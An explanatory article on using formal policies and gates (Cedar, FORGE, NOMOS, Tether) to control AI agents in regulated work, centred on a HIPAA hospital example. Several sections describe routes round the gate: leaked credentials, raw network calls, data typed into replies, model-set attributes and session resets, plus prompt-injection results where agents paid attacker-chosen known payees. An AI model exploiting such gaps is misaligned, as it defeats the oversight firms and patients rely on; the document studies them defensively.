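# Machine-checkable policies as compliance evidence for AI agents in regulated industries

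## When does a passed rule check show that the law was followed?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling other software. Each request it makes, whether to read a database, send a payment or release a file, is a tool call. When a bank or hospital gives work to an agent, the laws on payments or patient privacy apply to that work as they would to a clerk's. The firm still has the duty, meaning what the law requires of it as a court or regulator would read that law.

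An agent given a rule in plain English will follow it most of the time, which is not reliable enough for a regulated firm. Language models follow instructions only probabilistically, according to *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents at the operating-system level. They can break a rule through bad planning, hostile text planted in the material they read, or the side effects of a script. Engineers therefore enforce the rule outside the model. They write a policy, a set of rules in a formal language that a program can apply to a proposed tool call, and install a gate, software that checks each call against the policy and allows or blocks it. The facts used to apply the policy, such as the requester's role or the stated purpose, are its attributes.

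Policy languages are older than agents. The big cloud platforms have long used them to control who can access which resources, and *VIGIL* (2026) lists Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's alongside Cedar, a language designed for fine-grained permissions. Agents increase the need for an audit trail because they take a stream of consequential actions that no employee carries out. *Omega*, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), combines its policy language and enforcement engine with tamper-evident logs, partly for checking regulatory compliance. Each entry in such a log is a decision record that shows what the agent requested, which policy version applied, which attributes the policy read and what the gate decided.

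Compliance evidence is whatever a firm can put before a regulator, a court or an assessor (an auditor or other outside examiner) to show that it met its duty. Firms would like policies and decision records to count as such evidence, in large part because compliance is expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites an estimate of $61 billion for financial-crime compliance in the US and Canada, and another that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulation-related tasks. It proposes that enforcers be more lenient with firms that properly adopt approved compliance software. The proposal concerns AI systems that do compliance work, which are a broader and less predictable class of tool than a gate applying fixed rules, so if it is sound for them, it should be at least as sound for gates. Whether it is sound depends on what a passed check shows.

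### The argument

Let A be the set of actions the agent takes, S the set of actions the policy permits, and L the set of lawful actions. The case for treating a passed check as proof of compliance is then one line long:

If A ⊆ S and S ⊆ L, then A ⊆ L.

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If the policy permits every action the agent took (the first premise), and the law permits everything the policy permits (the second), then every action the agent took was lawful. This reasoning is valid, so any doubt about the conclusion must be about the premises.

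The two premises make sense only if A, S and L contain the same kind of thing. Each member is best treated as a course of conduct together with its circumstances, because a single tool call is too small a unit. A hospital could send an insurer one month of a patient's notes on each of twelve days, and although each release would be modest, the insurer would end up with the whole year. *Sapien* (2026) handles this by defining a policy over sequences. Its gate permits a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, form the beginning of some sequence that the policy allows. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also tracks dependencies between agents, which matters when one agent fetches a chart and another emails it.

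Software can check the first premise. If every action has to pass through the gate, and the gate applies the policy correctly to true attributes, then A ⊆ S holds by construction and the decision records document it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent can skip consulting the policy engine, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without passing through the engine, and only enforced compliance gives a guarantee. Even an enforced gate on tool calls can miss violations that occur indirectly, such as through a script that launches another program. Because *ActPlane* covered these indirect routes, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations on its benchmark as the alternatives it tested. Engineers know how to investigate these questions about software behavior.

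A program cannot establish the second premise on its own. It can compute with S, which is a formal object, but it cannot take L as input, because L consists of statutes, regulations, guidance and the rulings that courts and agencies have made or will make. A program can compare S with a second formal text and prove that one contains the other, but somebody has to write that second text from the law, and the same question then arises about it. A person who understands both the policy and the law therefore has to read them side by side and judge. *ActPlane* calls the distance between underspecified natural-language intent and concrete system actions a semantic gap. How much of this gap existing tools can close is still under study. *Machine-readable governance*, published in September 2026 by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, announced a project to find out whether rules such as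 purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose for which someone collected it) can be expressed in existing formal vocabularies and enforced when an agent acts.

The two premises are sufficient for A ⊆ L, but not necessary. If a policy permits some unlawful actions but the agent never takes them, the firm has still obeyed the law. Such a defect is therefore not proof of a breach, and a policy may still contain one after a year without breaches.

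### A hospital, an insurer and the minimum necessary rule

A US hospital might use an agent to answer insurers' requests for patient records. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs these disclosures. It binds "covered entities", which include most hospitals and health insurers. Section 164.502(b) of title 45 in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires a covered entity disclosing patient information to "make reasonable efforts to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary" for the purpose of the disclosure.

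The section also lists cases where the minimum necessary rule does not apply, the most important being treatment. If a cardiologist asks for a chart to treat the patient, the rule does not limit what the hospital sends. An insurer's request is usually for "payment", which has no such exception and which the eCFR defines to include claims adjudication, review of medical necessity and preauthorization. The hospital could therefore violate the rule by sending the insurer the same pages it was free to send the cardiologist.

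"Treatment" includes a provider's coordination of care with a third party, but care coordination also appears in the definition of "health care operations", which covers insurers' own programs and has no general exception to the minimum necessary standard. An agent therefore can't tell which rules apply just from the words "care coordination" on a request form. The rules are also changing. HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, proposed amending the Privacy Rule in 2021, and a summary from the Privacy Security Academy (2025) lists among the proposals a minimum necessary exception for health plans' case management and care coordination. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, records that HHS published its final rule on November 19, 2026, with an effective date of January 19, 2027. L changes on that date,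 but S stays the same until somebody edits it, so a hospital that wrote its policy from the regulation as it stood in July 2026 has to check it against the new text. The provisions on care coordination are a good place to start.

Section 164.514(d), given in full in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, sets out how the hospital must carry out the duty. The hospital must have written procedures, which may be standard protocols, that limit disclosures it makes "on a routine and recurring basis" to the amount reasonably necessary. HHS's guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, confirms that these disclosures do not need individual review. For all other disclosures, the hospital must develop criteria and review each request individually against them.

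A few further provisions bear on the agent's work:

- The hospital may rely on another covered entity's request as being the minimum necessary, if that reliance is reasonable under the circumstances. Insurers are covered entities, so this will come up constantly. HHS adds that the hospital never has to rely on the request and keeps its own discretion.
- It may not send an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as reasonably necessary. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of answers to common questions, the hospital can write that justification into its procedures in advance for identified purposes.
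- It must verify the identity and authority of a requester it does not already know.
- The rule exempts data elements that the federal standards for electronic transactions require, so the agent's harder cases are requests for notes and results beyond those elements.

For routine disclosures, the regulation provides for a rule fixed in advance, and a policy that a gate can apply is a natural way to write one. Non-routine requests require individual review. If a gate answered one without that review, the hospital would be in breach of section 164.514(d) even if the gate released the right pages. The policy can hold such requests for review if it can recognize them. The regulation does not explicitly require a human reviewer, and its text leaves open whether review by the agent itself would be enough.

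The words "reasonable efforts" also make the boundary of L unclear. The duty is partly about how the hospital limits disclosures, so one excessive release may not be a breach if the hospital took proper care, and running a well-designed gate is arguably part of that care. As a result, nobody can say whether some disclosures belong in L until HHS or a court decides.

### Two ways for the policy to be wrong

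The set of actions the policy permits (S) can differ from the set the law allows (L) in two ways. The policy may permit actions that the law forbids (S − L), and it may block actions that the law allows (L − S).

A real request shows how an action can fall in S − L. An insurer asked for a patient's information for an entire year, although the patient had been its member for only part of that year. It said it needed the records for risk adjustment, which adjusts payments to insurers for how sick their members are. Health Data Management's *Why ‘minimum necessary’ rules help restrict info requests* grants that the answer might depend on the facts but finds the request overly broad. Suppose the hospital's policy permits release when the requester is a verified insurer, the purpose is payment and the records are less than a year old. Risk adjustment counts as payment under the regulation, so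 the request meets every condition and the gate allows the release. The hospital could say that it relied on another covered entity's request only if the reliance was reasonable, which is hard to argue for months when the patient was not that insurer's member. The disclosure is therefore probably unlawful even though it passed the check.

Suppose the hospital reacts by capping every release at 90 days of notes. An insurer deciding whether to approve a hip replacement may well need a longer history of failed treatments. The gate then blocks a lawful disclosure, the approval stalls and the patient waits. This error is in L − S, which the A, S, L argument does not cover. Even a policy that permits nothing satisfies S ⊆ L. Regulators looking for privacy breaches would find none at a hospital with such a policy, but it would burden patients and the staff who have to work around the gate.

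The hospital cannot always reduce one error without increasing the other. If two requests have identical attributes but only one is lawful, a rule based only on those attributes will either permit both or block both. To avoid this, the policy has to use another attribute (in the insurer's case, the patient's dates of membership) or send the request to someone who can investigate it.

### Duties to act

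The argument so far treats the law only as a limit on what the agent does. It does not cover duties that require the firm to act. Under section 164.502(a)(2), the hospital must give patients their own information when they request it under the access provisions, and must disclose information to HHS when the department requires it to investigate compliance. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that the final rule of November 2026 will require hospitals to answer patients' requests as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible extension of 30 days. Hospitals must comply from mid-July 2027, 180 days after the rule's effective date.

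If an agent ignored every patient's request, it would take no actions, so A would be empty. The empty set is contained in every set, so the first premise (A ⊆ S) and the conclusion (A ⊆ L) would both hold, whatever the policy permitted, even though the hospital broke the law every day. A gate could not prevent this even if the policy forbade the sequence "a request arrives, the deadline passes, nobody answers", because a gate works by blocking tool calls and here there is no call to block. The hospital needs a timer and an alarm, and its evidence has to compare the requests it received with the answers it sent, since even a complete log of allowed and blocked calls would not be enough.

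### Showing, proving and legal effect

Suppose a patient complains about a disclosure to an insurer, HHS investigates, and the hospital produces the policy and the decision record. People discussing whether such material "counts" tend to treat three separate questions as one.

The hospital will seldom have trouble getting the record considered in an HHS investigation, since HHS will generally want to see how the hospital reached its decision. A court may ask more about who made the record, how, and whether anyone could have altered it.

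A well-kept record is strong evidence that this disclosure satisfied this version of the policy, but by itself it is weak evidence that the policy matched section 164.502(b). The evidence for that match is stronger if the hospital can also produce the reasoning its lawyers used to decide what insurers routinely need for this type of claim.

It is up to legislators and regulators to decide what legal effect a passed check should have, and strong evidence does not settle that choice. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests several options for firms that properly use approved systems: fewer or less invasive inspections, a rebuttable presumption of compliance (the law treats the firm as compliant until the other side proves otherwise), or a statute making proper use conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would bar negligence suits. It would deny all of these to a firm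 that gave the system incomplete or misleading information. It also says that regulators would need to be confident that the systems, properly implemented, achieve the intended safety results in deployment. For a gate, this would largely mean being confident that S ⊆ L, so a regulator who grants the presumption without examining the policy is assuming the disputed premise.

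## How a gate outside the model allows or blocks an agent's actions

A firm can rely on the first premise (A ⊆ S) only if every action passes through the gate and the attributes it reads are accurate. A language model can't release a record or move money by itself. It writes text that names a tool and fills in the tool's arguments, and ordinary software around the model runs the tool. The natural place for the gate is therefore between the model's output and the software that runs the tool.

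*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an article by engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives reasons for placing the gate outside the model. Instructions in the model's prompt can fail through error or hostile text, and checks scattered through the code of many tools are hard to audit. A single checkpoint outside both is easier to inspect. Amazon's product of this kind, AgentCore Policy, became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Microsoft has also published an open specification for the same layer, the Agent Control Specification.

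### One tool call from proposal to record

Suppose a claims clerk at an insurer logs in to the hospital's portal and requests three months of a patient's notes.

1. The agent reads the request and proposes a call to a tool named ReleaseRecords, with the patient and the dates as arguments.
2. A gateway, the server that carries traffic between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call before the tool runs.
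3. The gate collects the attributes that the policy refers to. Some are in the call itself, and others come from the login system or the hospital's databases.
4. A policy engine applies the policy to those attributes and returns "allow" or "deny".
5. The gateway forwards an allowed call to the tool. For a denied call it returns an error message, and the agent can respond by, say, requesting fewer months.
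6. The gate stores a decision record.

AWS's product documentation page *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode that lets a firm see what a new rule would do before enforcing it. A denial logged in this mode is not evidence that the gate blocked the action.

### The hospital's policy in Cedar

AgentCore Policy uses Cedar, which AWS developed and released as open source. A Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid`. The parentheses hold the principal (who is asking), the action and the resource (what the action affects). Conditions follow under `when` and exceptions under `unless`. The hospital could write its policy for insurers as two rules:

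```
// Rule 1: routine releases to insurers
permit (
  principal is Insurer,
  action == Action::"ReleaseRecords",
  resource is PatientChart
)
when {
  principal.verified &&
  context.purpose == "payment" &&
  context.from >= context.coverageStart &&
  context.to <= context.coverageEnd
};

// Rule 2: no entire chart without a justification
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ReleaseRecords",
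  resource
)
when { context.entireChart }
unless { context.justificationOnFile };
```

The word `context` introduces facts about this call, and `&&` means "and". Rule 1 permits a release to a verified insurer for payment if the requested dates fall within the patient's coverage by that insurer. Rule 2 encodes the regulation's ban on sending an entire medical record without a specific justification. AgentCore uses its own names for some of these parts, but the structure is the same.

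Here are two requests, the second modeled on the insurer that wanted a full year of records for a patient it had covered for only part of it:

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Verified insurer | yes | yes |
| Purpose | payment | payment |
| Dates requested | March to May 2026 | January to December 2025 |
| Dates of coverage | January to December 2026 | July to December 2025 |
| Entire chart | no | no |
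| Rule 1 (`permit`) | matches | does not match |
| Rule 2 (`forbid`) | does not match | does not match |
| Decision | allow | deny |

The gate blocks request B because no rule permits it, even though no rule forbids it either. Engineers call this convention default deny. If request A had been for the entire chart, with no justification on file, both rules would have matched. In Cedar, a single matching `forbid` overrides every matching `permit`, whatever order the rules are in. Under these two conventions, many mistakes lead to refusals. If the hospital's lawyers forget a type of request, the gate blocks it, and a colleague who later adds a `permit` can't accidentally cancel Rule 2.

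The policy blocks some lawful releases. If a patient changed insurers last month and now needs a hip replacement, the new insurer may have good reason to see older notes, but Rule 1 won't permit it. Cedar only returns allow or deny, so the hospital's software has to pass blocked requests to a reviewer, and the policy needs another `permit` for releases the reviewer has approved.

### Routes around the gate

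A policy has no effect on an action that never reaches the gate. AgentCore evaluates the tool calls that go through its gateway. If the hospital's agent also has a database password for running reports, it can read charts directly, and no decision record will show that it did. The hospital has to withdraw such credentials before it can rely on the gate.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents a gate named FORGE, whose guarantee depends on two conditions. Every agent action must pass through the gate ("complete mediation"), and the facts supplied to the policy must be true ("faithful observation"). FORGE attaches to the places in an agent's code where the agent calls tools or sends web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses FORGE, and the guarantee does not cover what that code does.

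The agent's written replies are a less obvious way around the gate. In FORGE's tests with hostile instructions planted in the material an agent read, a small share of attacks succeeded under the main policy even though the gate had not let the attacker's tool calls through. These attacks used the agent's final text answer, which the gate did not check. A hospital agent that has properly opened a chart could type the chart's contents into a chat with the insurer's clerk. The hospital can prevent this by making every outgoing message a tool call, so that the gate checks messages too.

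AgentCore also reduces the number of calls it has to block. According to AWS, when the agent requests a list of its tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policy would always deny, so the model gets no indication that the tool exists.

### Where attributes come from

The hospital's policy reads facts from several sources, some more trustworthy than others. The login system shows whether the insurer is verified, using a signed token that the model can't alter. The coverage dates come from the hospital's enrollment records. The requested dates and the `entireChart` setting come from the model, which wrote the tool call.

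The model can safely supply the dates because the tool releases exactly the months named in the call. Even if the model writes the wrong months, the gate checks the same months that the tool would release. The tool ignores the stated purpose, however, so a model that writes "payment" on every call would get more releases through the gate without changing anything else about them. The hospital should therefore take the purpose from a field that the insurer's clerk fills in. The clerk could also misstate it, but the insurer is another covered entity, and the regulation lets the hospital rely on its statement when that is reasonable.

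Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a gate that applies this idea strictly. Its store of facts accepts data from tool results and the user's own messages, but never from the agent's claims. If hostile text in a document convinces the agent that the account holder approved a transfer, the agent may repeat the claim, but the gate still has no record of an approval. Each confirmation expires after one use. In one test, the customer confirmed a booking, which then failed on a formatting error. The gate blocked the agent's silent retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a human.

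A gate that trusts tool results still depends on the databases behind them and on whatever process writes to those databases. Yu and colleagues warn that someone who can get a false entry into a payment history could make a stranger look like a known payee. In the hospital's case, the control depends partly on the accuracy of its enrollment records.

Attributes can also be missing. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, such as one caused by a missing attribute. If the coverage dates are missing, Cedar skips Rule 1 and the gate blocks the release. If the `entireChart` setting is missing, Cedar skips Rule 2 and the gate may release the whole chart. NOMOS has the same asymmetry, so its compiler generally writes approval requirements as conditions that must hold before the gate permits a call. The hospital could do the same by moving the test in Rule 2 into Rule 1, or it could require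 the setting in every call.

### Sequences of calls

Cedar evaluates each call without reference to earlier ones, so Rule 1 would let an insurer collect a full year of a covered patient's data through twelve monthly releases. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent has already done. A Dogwood rule can require a matching approval from the past hour, count earlier events, or add up amounts.

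Rules of this kind are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) retells an example from the announcement, in which a policy caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent submits three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the gate allows all three because the total is still zero when each request arrives. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and the gate then denies the third.

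Dogwood as AgentCore runs it would not help with the twelve releases. According to AWS, a condition can cover at most the past 24 hours, and the engine keeps a separate history for each session. The caller supplies the session identifier, so it can reset the count by starting a new session. The hospital would have to keep its own running total for each patient and insurer and pass it to the policy as an ordinary attribute. Cedar's automated analysis tools also cannot analyze policies that contain conditions on history.

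A policy may depend on where information came from, which a count or total doesn't show. FORGE records the messages, tool calls and tool results in a system of agents as a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Its policies are written in Datalog, a logic language that can follow these arrows through any number of steps. One rule marks an event as tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event, and a second rule does the same for sensitive data. A third rule blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both an untrusted source and sensitive data.

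One test of approvals in FORGE used a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes. Each agent was supposed to register with a supervisor before reading drug-label data from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without FORGE, the agents read the data without approval 40 times in 15 trials; with it, they never did. After each refusal, the agent registered and tried again. The system reached the correct answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE, which added about eight seconds per trial.

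Agents that write software are harder to control because they run operating system commands, and a single command can start a program that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network traffic. It records which files the program opens and where it tries to send data. If the policy permits all of this, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it deletes the copy.

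Tether also attaches a label such as Public or Sensitive to each file and passes the label along whenever data moves. In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a status report and Tether allows it. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory into the report and runs the same upload command, which Tether blocks because the report now carries the Sensitive label. Tether also blocks the upload if the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files.

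On two benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent). These results probably overstate its performance somewhat, because the team refined the policy by testing drafts on runs from the benchmarks, and the scope excluded background programs and database queries. The scope also excluded attacks that are harmful only because of what the content means, such as malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. No gate of this type can detect such attacks. Of the 74 mistakes, 17 came from commands that search every file on the machine. Tether treats every file the search opened as one the agent has read, and blocks the agent's later actions on that basis.

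### Checks by a second language model

A second language model could review the agent's actions instead. It can judge content, and nobody has to write formal rules for it. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor of this kind in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the same runs. Auto Mode caught 91.6 percent of attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 percent of harmless runs. When it was given Tether's policy to read, it wrongly blocked only 3.5 percent, fewer than Tether, but the share of attacks it caught fell to 89.2 percent. The comparison favors Tether because it covers only attacks that Tether can model. For compliance, it matters more that Auto Mode could reach different verdicts on the same run, whereas an assessor can feed the attributes from a past decision into a Cedar policy and expect the same result.

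The strongest reason to use a model anyway is that some required steps involve no consequential tool call. In telecom support, for example, an agent may have to diagnose a fault before prescribing a fix, and a gate that checks only calls that change an account would miss a skipped diagnosis. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a written policy into a flowchart of the required procedure. Each time the customer writes, a second model works out how far the conversation has got and tells the agent what to do next. In simulated telecom support, the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 19 to 61 percent.

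Kang and colleagues call PolicyGuide "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee" and write that it should not be the sole control for high-stakes actions. The version they tested intercepts the first unauthorized change but doesn't intervene again until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately tries again will succeed. If the second model fails with an error, the agent carries on without it. These choices are sensible for a system meant to keep conversations moving, but they mean that a record of an interception doesn't show that the action never happened. A firm could use PolicyGuide to guide the agent through the procedure and a fixed gate to make the final decision on each tool call.

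### Results from NOMOS

The NOMOS paper reports unusually detailed measurements of what a fixed gate changes. Its system compiles a plain-English policy document into rules in four passes. The first pass splits the document into clauses. In the second, a language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing each rule's conditions from a fixed list. The model does this five times, and a rule is kept only if it appears in a majority of the runs. The third pass checks each proposed rule against the names and arguments of the available tools, without using a language model. The fourth writes out the final rules, each with the sentence it came from.

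Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, into rules. The compiler's third pass repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (37 percent) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13 percent). Merging duplicates and dropping minority proposals left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. One retail proposal turned "authenticate the customer first" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. In a separate run with all checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

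A rule can also run without error and still misstate the policy. The compiler turned a telecom policy's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The rule passed every check in the third pass. The team caught the error by replaying the rules over old transcripts, where this one would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well.

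The main results concern calls that change something, such as a booking or an order. The team counted violations with a separate set of rules they wrote by hand, to avoid grading the gate by its own rules. The last two rows below follow from these counts and the team's log of refusals.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
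| Violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Calls without a violation | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Attempts the gate refused | | 226 | | 208 |

The gate mostly removed airline calls that broke the policy, since the total number of calls fell by two thirds but the number without a violation barely changed. The second number matters because a gate that blocked every call would also have no violations. In retail, the number of calls without a violation rose, probably because most refusals there were for a missing customer confirmation, which the agent could then get. The share of airline tasks completed rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent, which could be due to chance, but the gain in completing the same task two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant. Retail showed no significant change. In FORGE's results on the same benchmark, with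 stronger models, success also rose, from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for retail tasks.

The violation rates depend on how one reads the policy. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change, and the hand-written rules require a new "yes" for every call. Under those rules, the rates without a gate are 66.3 percent for airline and 30.8 percent for retail. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the rates without a gate are 36.8 and 13.6 percent, and the gate lowers them to 2.6 and 5.3 percent.

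Most of the remaining retail violations got through because of gaps in the compiled rules, and 21 of the 40 broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. The airline rules were instead too strict. They refused cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets, which the policy allows if the flights stay the same. The hand-written rules contained the same misreading, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The team found the error only by using another language model to check refusals against the full policy.

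### The cost to legitimate work

Yu and colleagues measured protection against hostile instructions using AgentDojo, a benchmark with four kinds of office task. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each kind of task.

| | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
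| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, files) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough that they could be due to chance. The loss in Slack makes the agent close to useless, because a rule lets it write only to people, channels and addresses that the user has named. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay. A Slack user says something like "summarize the article Bob posted", and the agent has to find the link by reading, which is also how it would come across an attacker's link. The rule treats both links the same way. FORGE had a similar loss on this benchmark with a different model. Its main policy cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but completed tasks also fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. A hospital agent that answers structured requests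 from known insurers resembles the banking case, while one that works through a shared inbox would be closer to Slack.

The zero for banking leaves out some payments that the customer never requested. The gate refused every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent responded to the planted instructions by paying someone else, nearly always the person whose details the attacker wanted. With a second model, Llama 3.3, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments came to $41,250. The policy permits payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, which included all of these recipients. The gate also required that the user had asked for the payment, but it treated any payment to a known payee as requested. The payments therefore satisfied the policy, and the benchmark counted no successful attack, although the customer lost money. Yu and colleagues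 suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they have not yet tested it.

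## What can be proved about a policy, and what the proof rests on

The NOMOS team caught its mistaken billing rule by replaying it over old transcripts, which worked because those transcripts happened to contain payment requests. All testing depends on someone supplying the right examples. With a language like Cedar, software can also answer some questions about a policy for every request the gate could receive.

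### All possible requests

A Cedar schema declares what a request can contain. The hospital's could look like this:

```
entity Insurer { verified: Bool };
entity PatientChart;
action ReleaseRecords appliesTo {
  principal: Insurer,
  resource: PatientChart,
  context: {
    purpose: String,
    from: datetime, to: datetime,
    coverageStart: datetime, coverageEnd: datetime,
    entireChart: Bool, justificationOnFile: Bool
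  }
};
```

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "request universe" for the set of all requests that fit a schema. A policy's "permit set" is the part of that universe the policy allows. The permit set corresponds to S in the A, S, L argument, except that its members are single calls, so a proof about it won't detect the twelve monthly releases.

The universe is too big to test. If each of the four dates can be any day in one decade, the dates alone have about 180 trillion combinations. A solver gets around this by treating the attributes as unknowns, like x and y in algebra. Cedar's symbolic compiler turns the policy into a logical formula about these unknowns, and the solver either finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. Each question about a policy P, or about P and a second policy Q, becomes a search for one request:

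| Question | The solver looks for a request that | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Is P's permit set empty? | P allows | P blocks everything |
| Does Q's permit set contain P's? | P allows and Q blocks | P is at least as strict as Q |
| Are P and Q equivalent? | only one of them allows | P and Q always decide alike |

When the solver checks containment or equivalence, any request it finds is a counterexample. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes restrictions on the language, such as leaving out general loops, that let a solver in principle always settle these questions. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that the median query of this kind took the solver less than 40 milliseconds in each of eight example applications.

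### A containment check by hand

Suppose the hospital's lawyers decide that the first and last dates an insurer requests must both fall within the patient's coverage. An engineer can write this requirement as a second policy, the boundary, and ask whether the boundary contains the hospital's policy. With shorter names for the dates, the boundary requires:

start ≤ from ≤ end, and start ≤ to ≤ end.

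Rule 1 of the hospital's policy seems to ensure this already, since it requires start ≤ from and to ≤ end. To check, we look for a request that the hospital's policy allows but the boundary blocks.

1. For the policy to allow the request, the insurer must be verified, the purpose must be "payment", and the dates must satisfy start ≤ from and to ≤ end. Setting `entireChart` to false keeps Rule 2 from matching.
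2. For the boundary to block the request, one of its four comparisons must fail. Rule 1 guarantees two of them, so the one that fails must be from ≤ end or start ≤ to.
3. Suppose from ≤ end fails, so the period requested starts after coverage ends. Because to ≤ end, the period must then finish before it starts. Nothing in the schema or the policy forbids that.

Filling in some dates gives a counterexample:

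| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| `verified` | true |
| `purpose` | "payment" |
| `coverageStart`, `coverageEnd` | July 1, 2025; December 31, 2025 |
| `from` | March 1, 2026 |
| `to` | August 31, 2025 |
| `entireChart` | false |

Once the gate allows this request, the result depends on the tool. The tool may find no notes and return nothing. But if its programmer made it swap dates that arrive in the wrong order, it will release notes from August 31 to March 1, including notes from the two months after the coverage ended. A tester who tried only sensible requests would have missed this.

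The hospital can fix the policy by adding `context.from <= context.to` to Rule 1. Every request the policy allows then satisfies start ≤ from ≤ to ≤ end, so all four comparisons hold and no counterexample exists. This chain of inequalities covers all 180 trillion combinations of dates, and a solver uses the same kind of reasoning.

Equivalence checks are useful when engineers reorganize a policy that lawyers have already reviewed. If the new version is equivalent to the old one, the lawyers' conclusions about what the old version permits still apply. For example, the hospital could move the test in Rule 2 (no entire chart without a justification) into Rule 1. The two versions are equivalent under the schema above, which makes every attribute mandatory. But if the hospital then adds a `permit` for releases that a human reviewer has approved, Rule 2 overrides it only in the old version. For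 the reorganized version, the solver would return an approved release of an entire chart with no justification on file. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* has an example of the opposite error, in which splitting a photo-sharing policy locks owners out of their own private photos.

### Rules that never apply

A policy that permits no requests passes any containment check vacuously, because it has no permitted request that could fall outside the boundary. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". No customer has both tiers, so the rule never permits a refund. An engineer who proves that a policy stays inside a boundary should therefore also prove that it allows the requests it is supposed to allow.

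Mistakes like this are easy to make. Torlak examined eight example applications that Cedar's own developers had published and found possible mistakes in three, such as rules that had no effect because another rule already covered the same requests.

A solver can't detect a rule that could match a possible request but never matches a real one. Rule 2 could easily become such a rule, because it depends on `entireChart`, which comes from the model. If all of a patient's notes fall within the coverage period, the model can request everything from the first note to the last and leave `entireChart` false. Rule 2 then doesn't match, Rule 1 allows the release, and the insurer gets the entire chart. The solver doesn't flag this, because the universe includes requests with `entireChart` set to true. The hospital should calculate `entireChart` from the chart itself. It could also count how often each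 rule has matched real requests, and investigate any rule with a count of zero.

### What the proof takes for granted

A solver's result about the hospital's policy depends on several things that the solver does not check:

- The schema has to describe the calls that actually reach the gate. AgentCore generates its schema from the descriptions of the tools, so a wrong description produces a wrong schema. Torlak's analyses also assume that every record a request or policy refers to exists, and she notes that nearly all interesting properties can fail otherwise.
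- The attribute values have to be true and every call has to pass through the gate, the same two conditions on which FORGE's guarantee depends.
- The solver has to be correct. Torlak's theorems about the analyses all include this as a condition.
- The gate has to run the version of the policy that the solver examined, and it has to block calls and not merely log them.
- Cedar's engine has to decide each request in the way the language's definition specifies.

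The hospital has to check most of these for itself, but Cedar's developers have done a lot of work on the engine.

### How Cedar's developers checked Cedar

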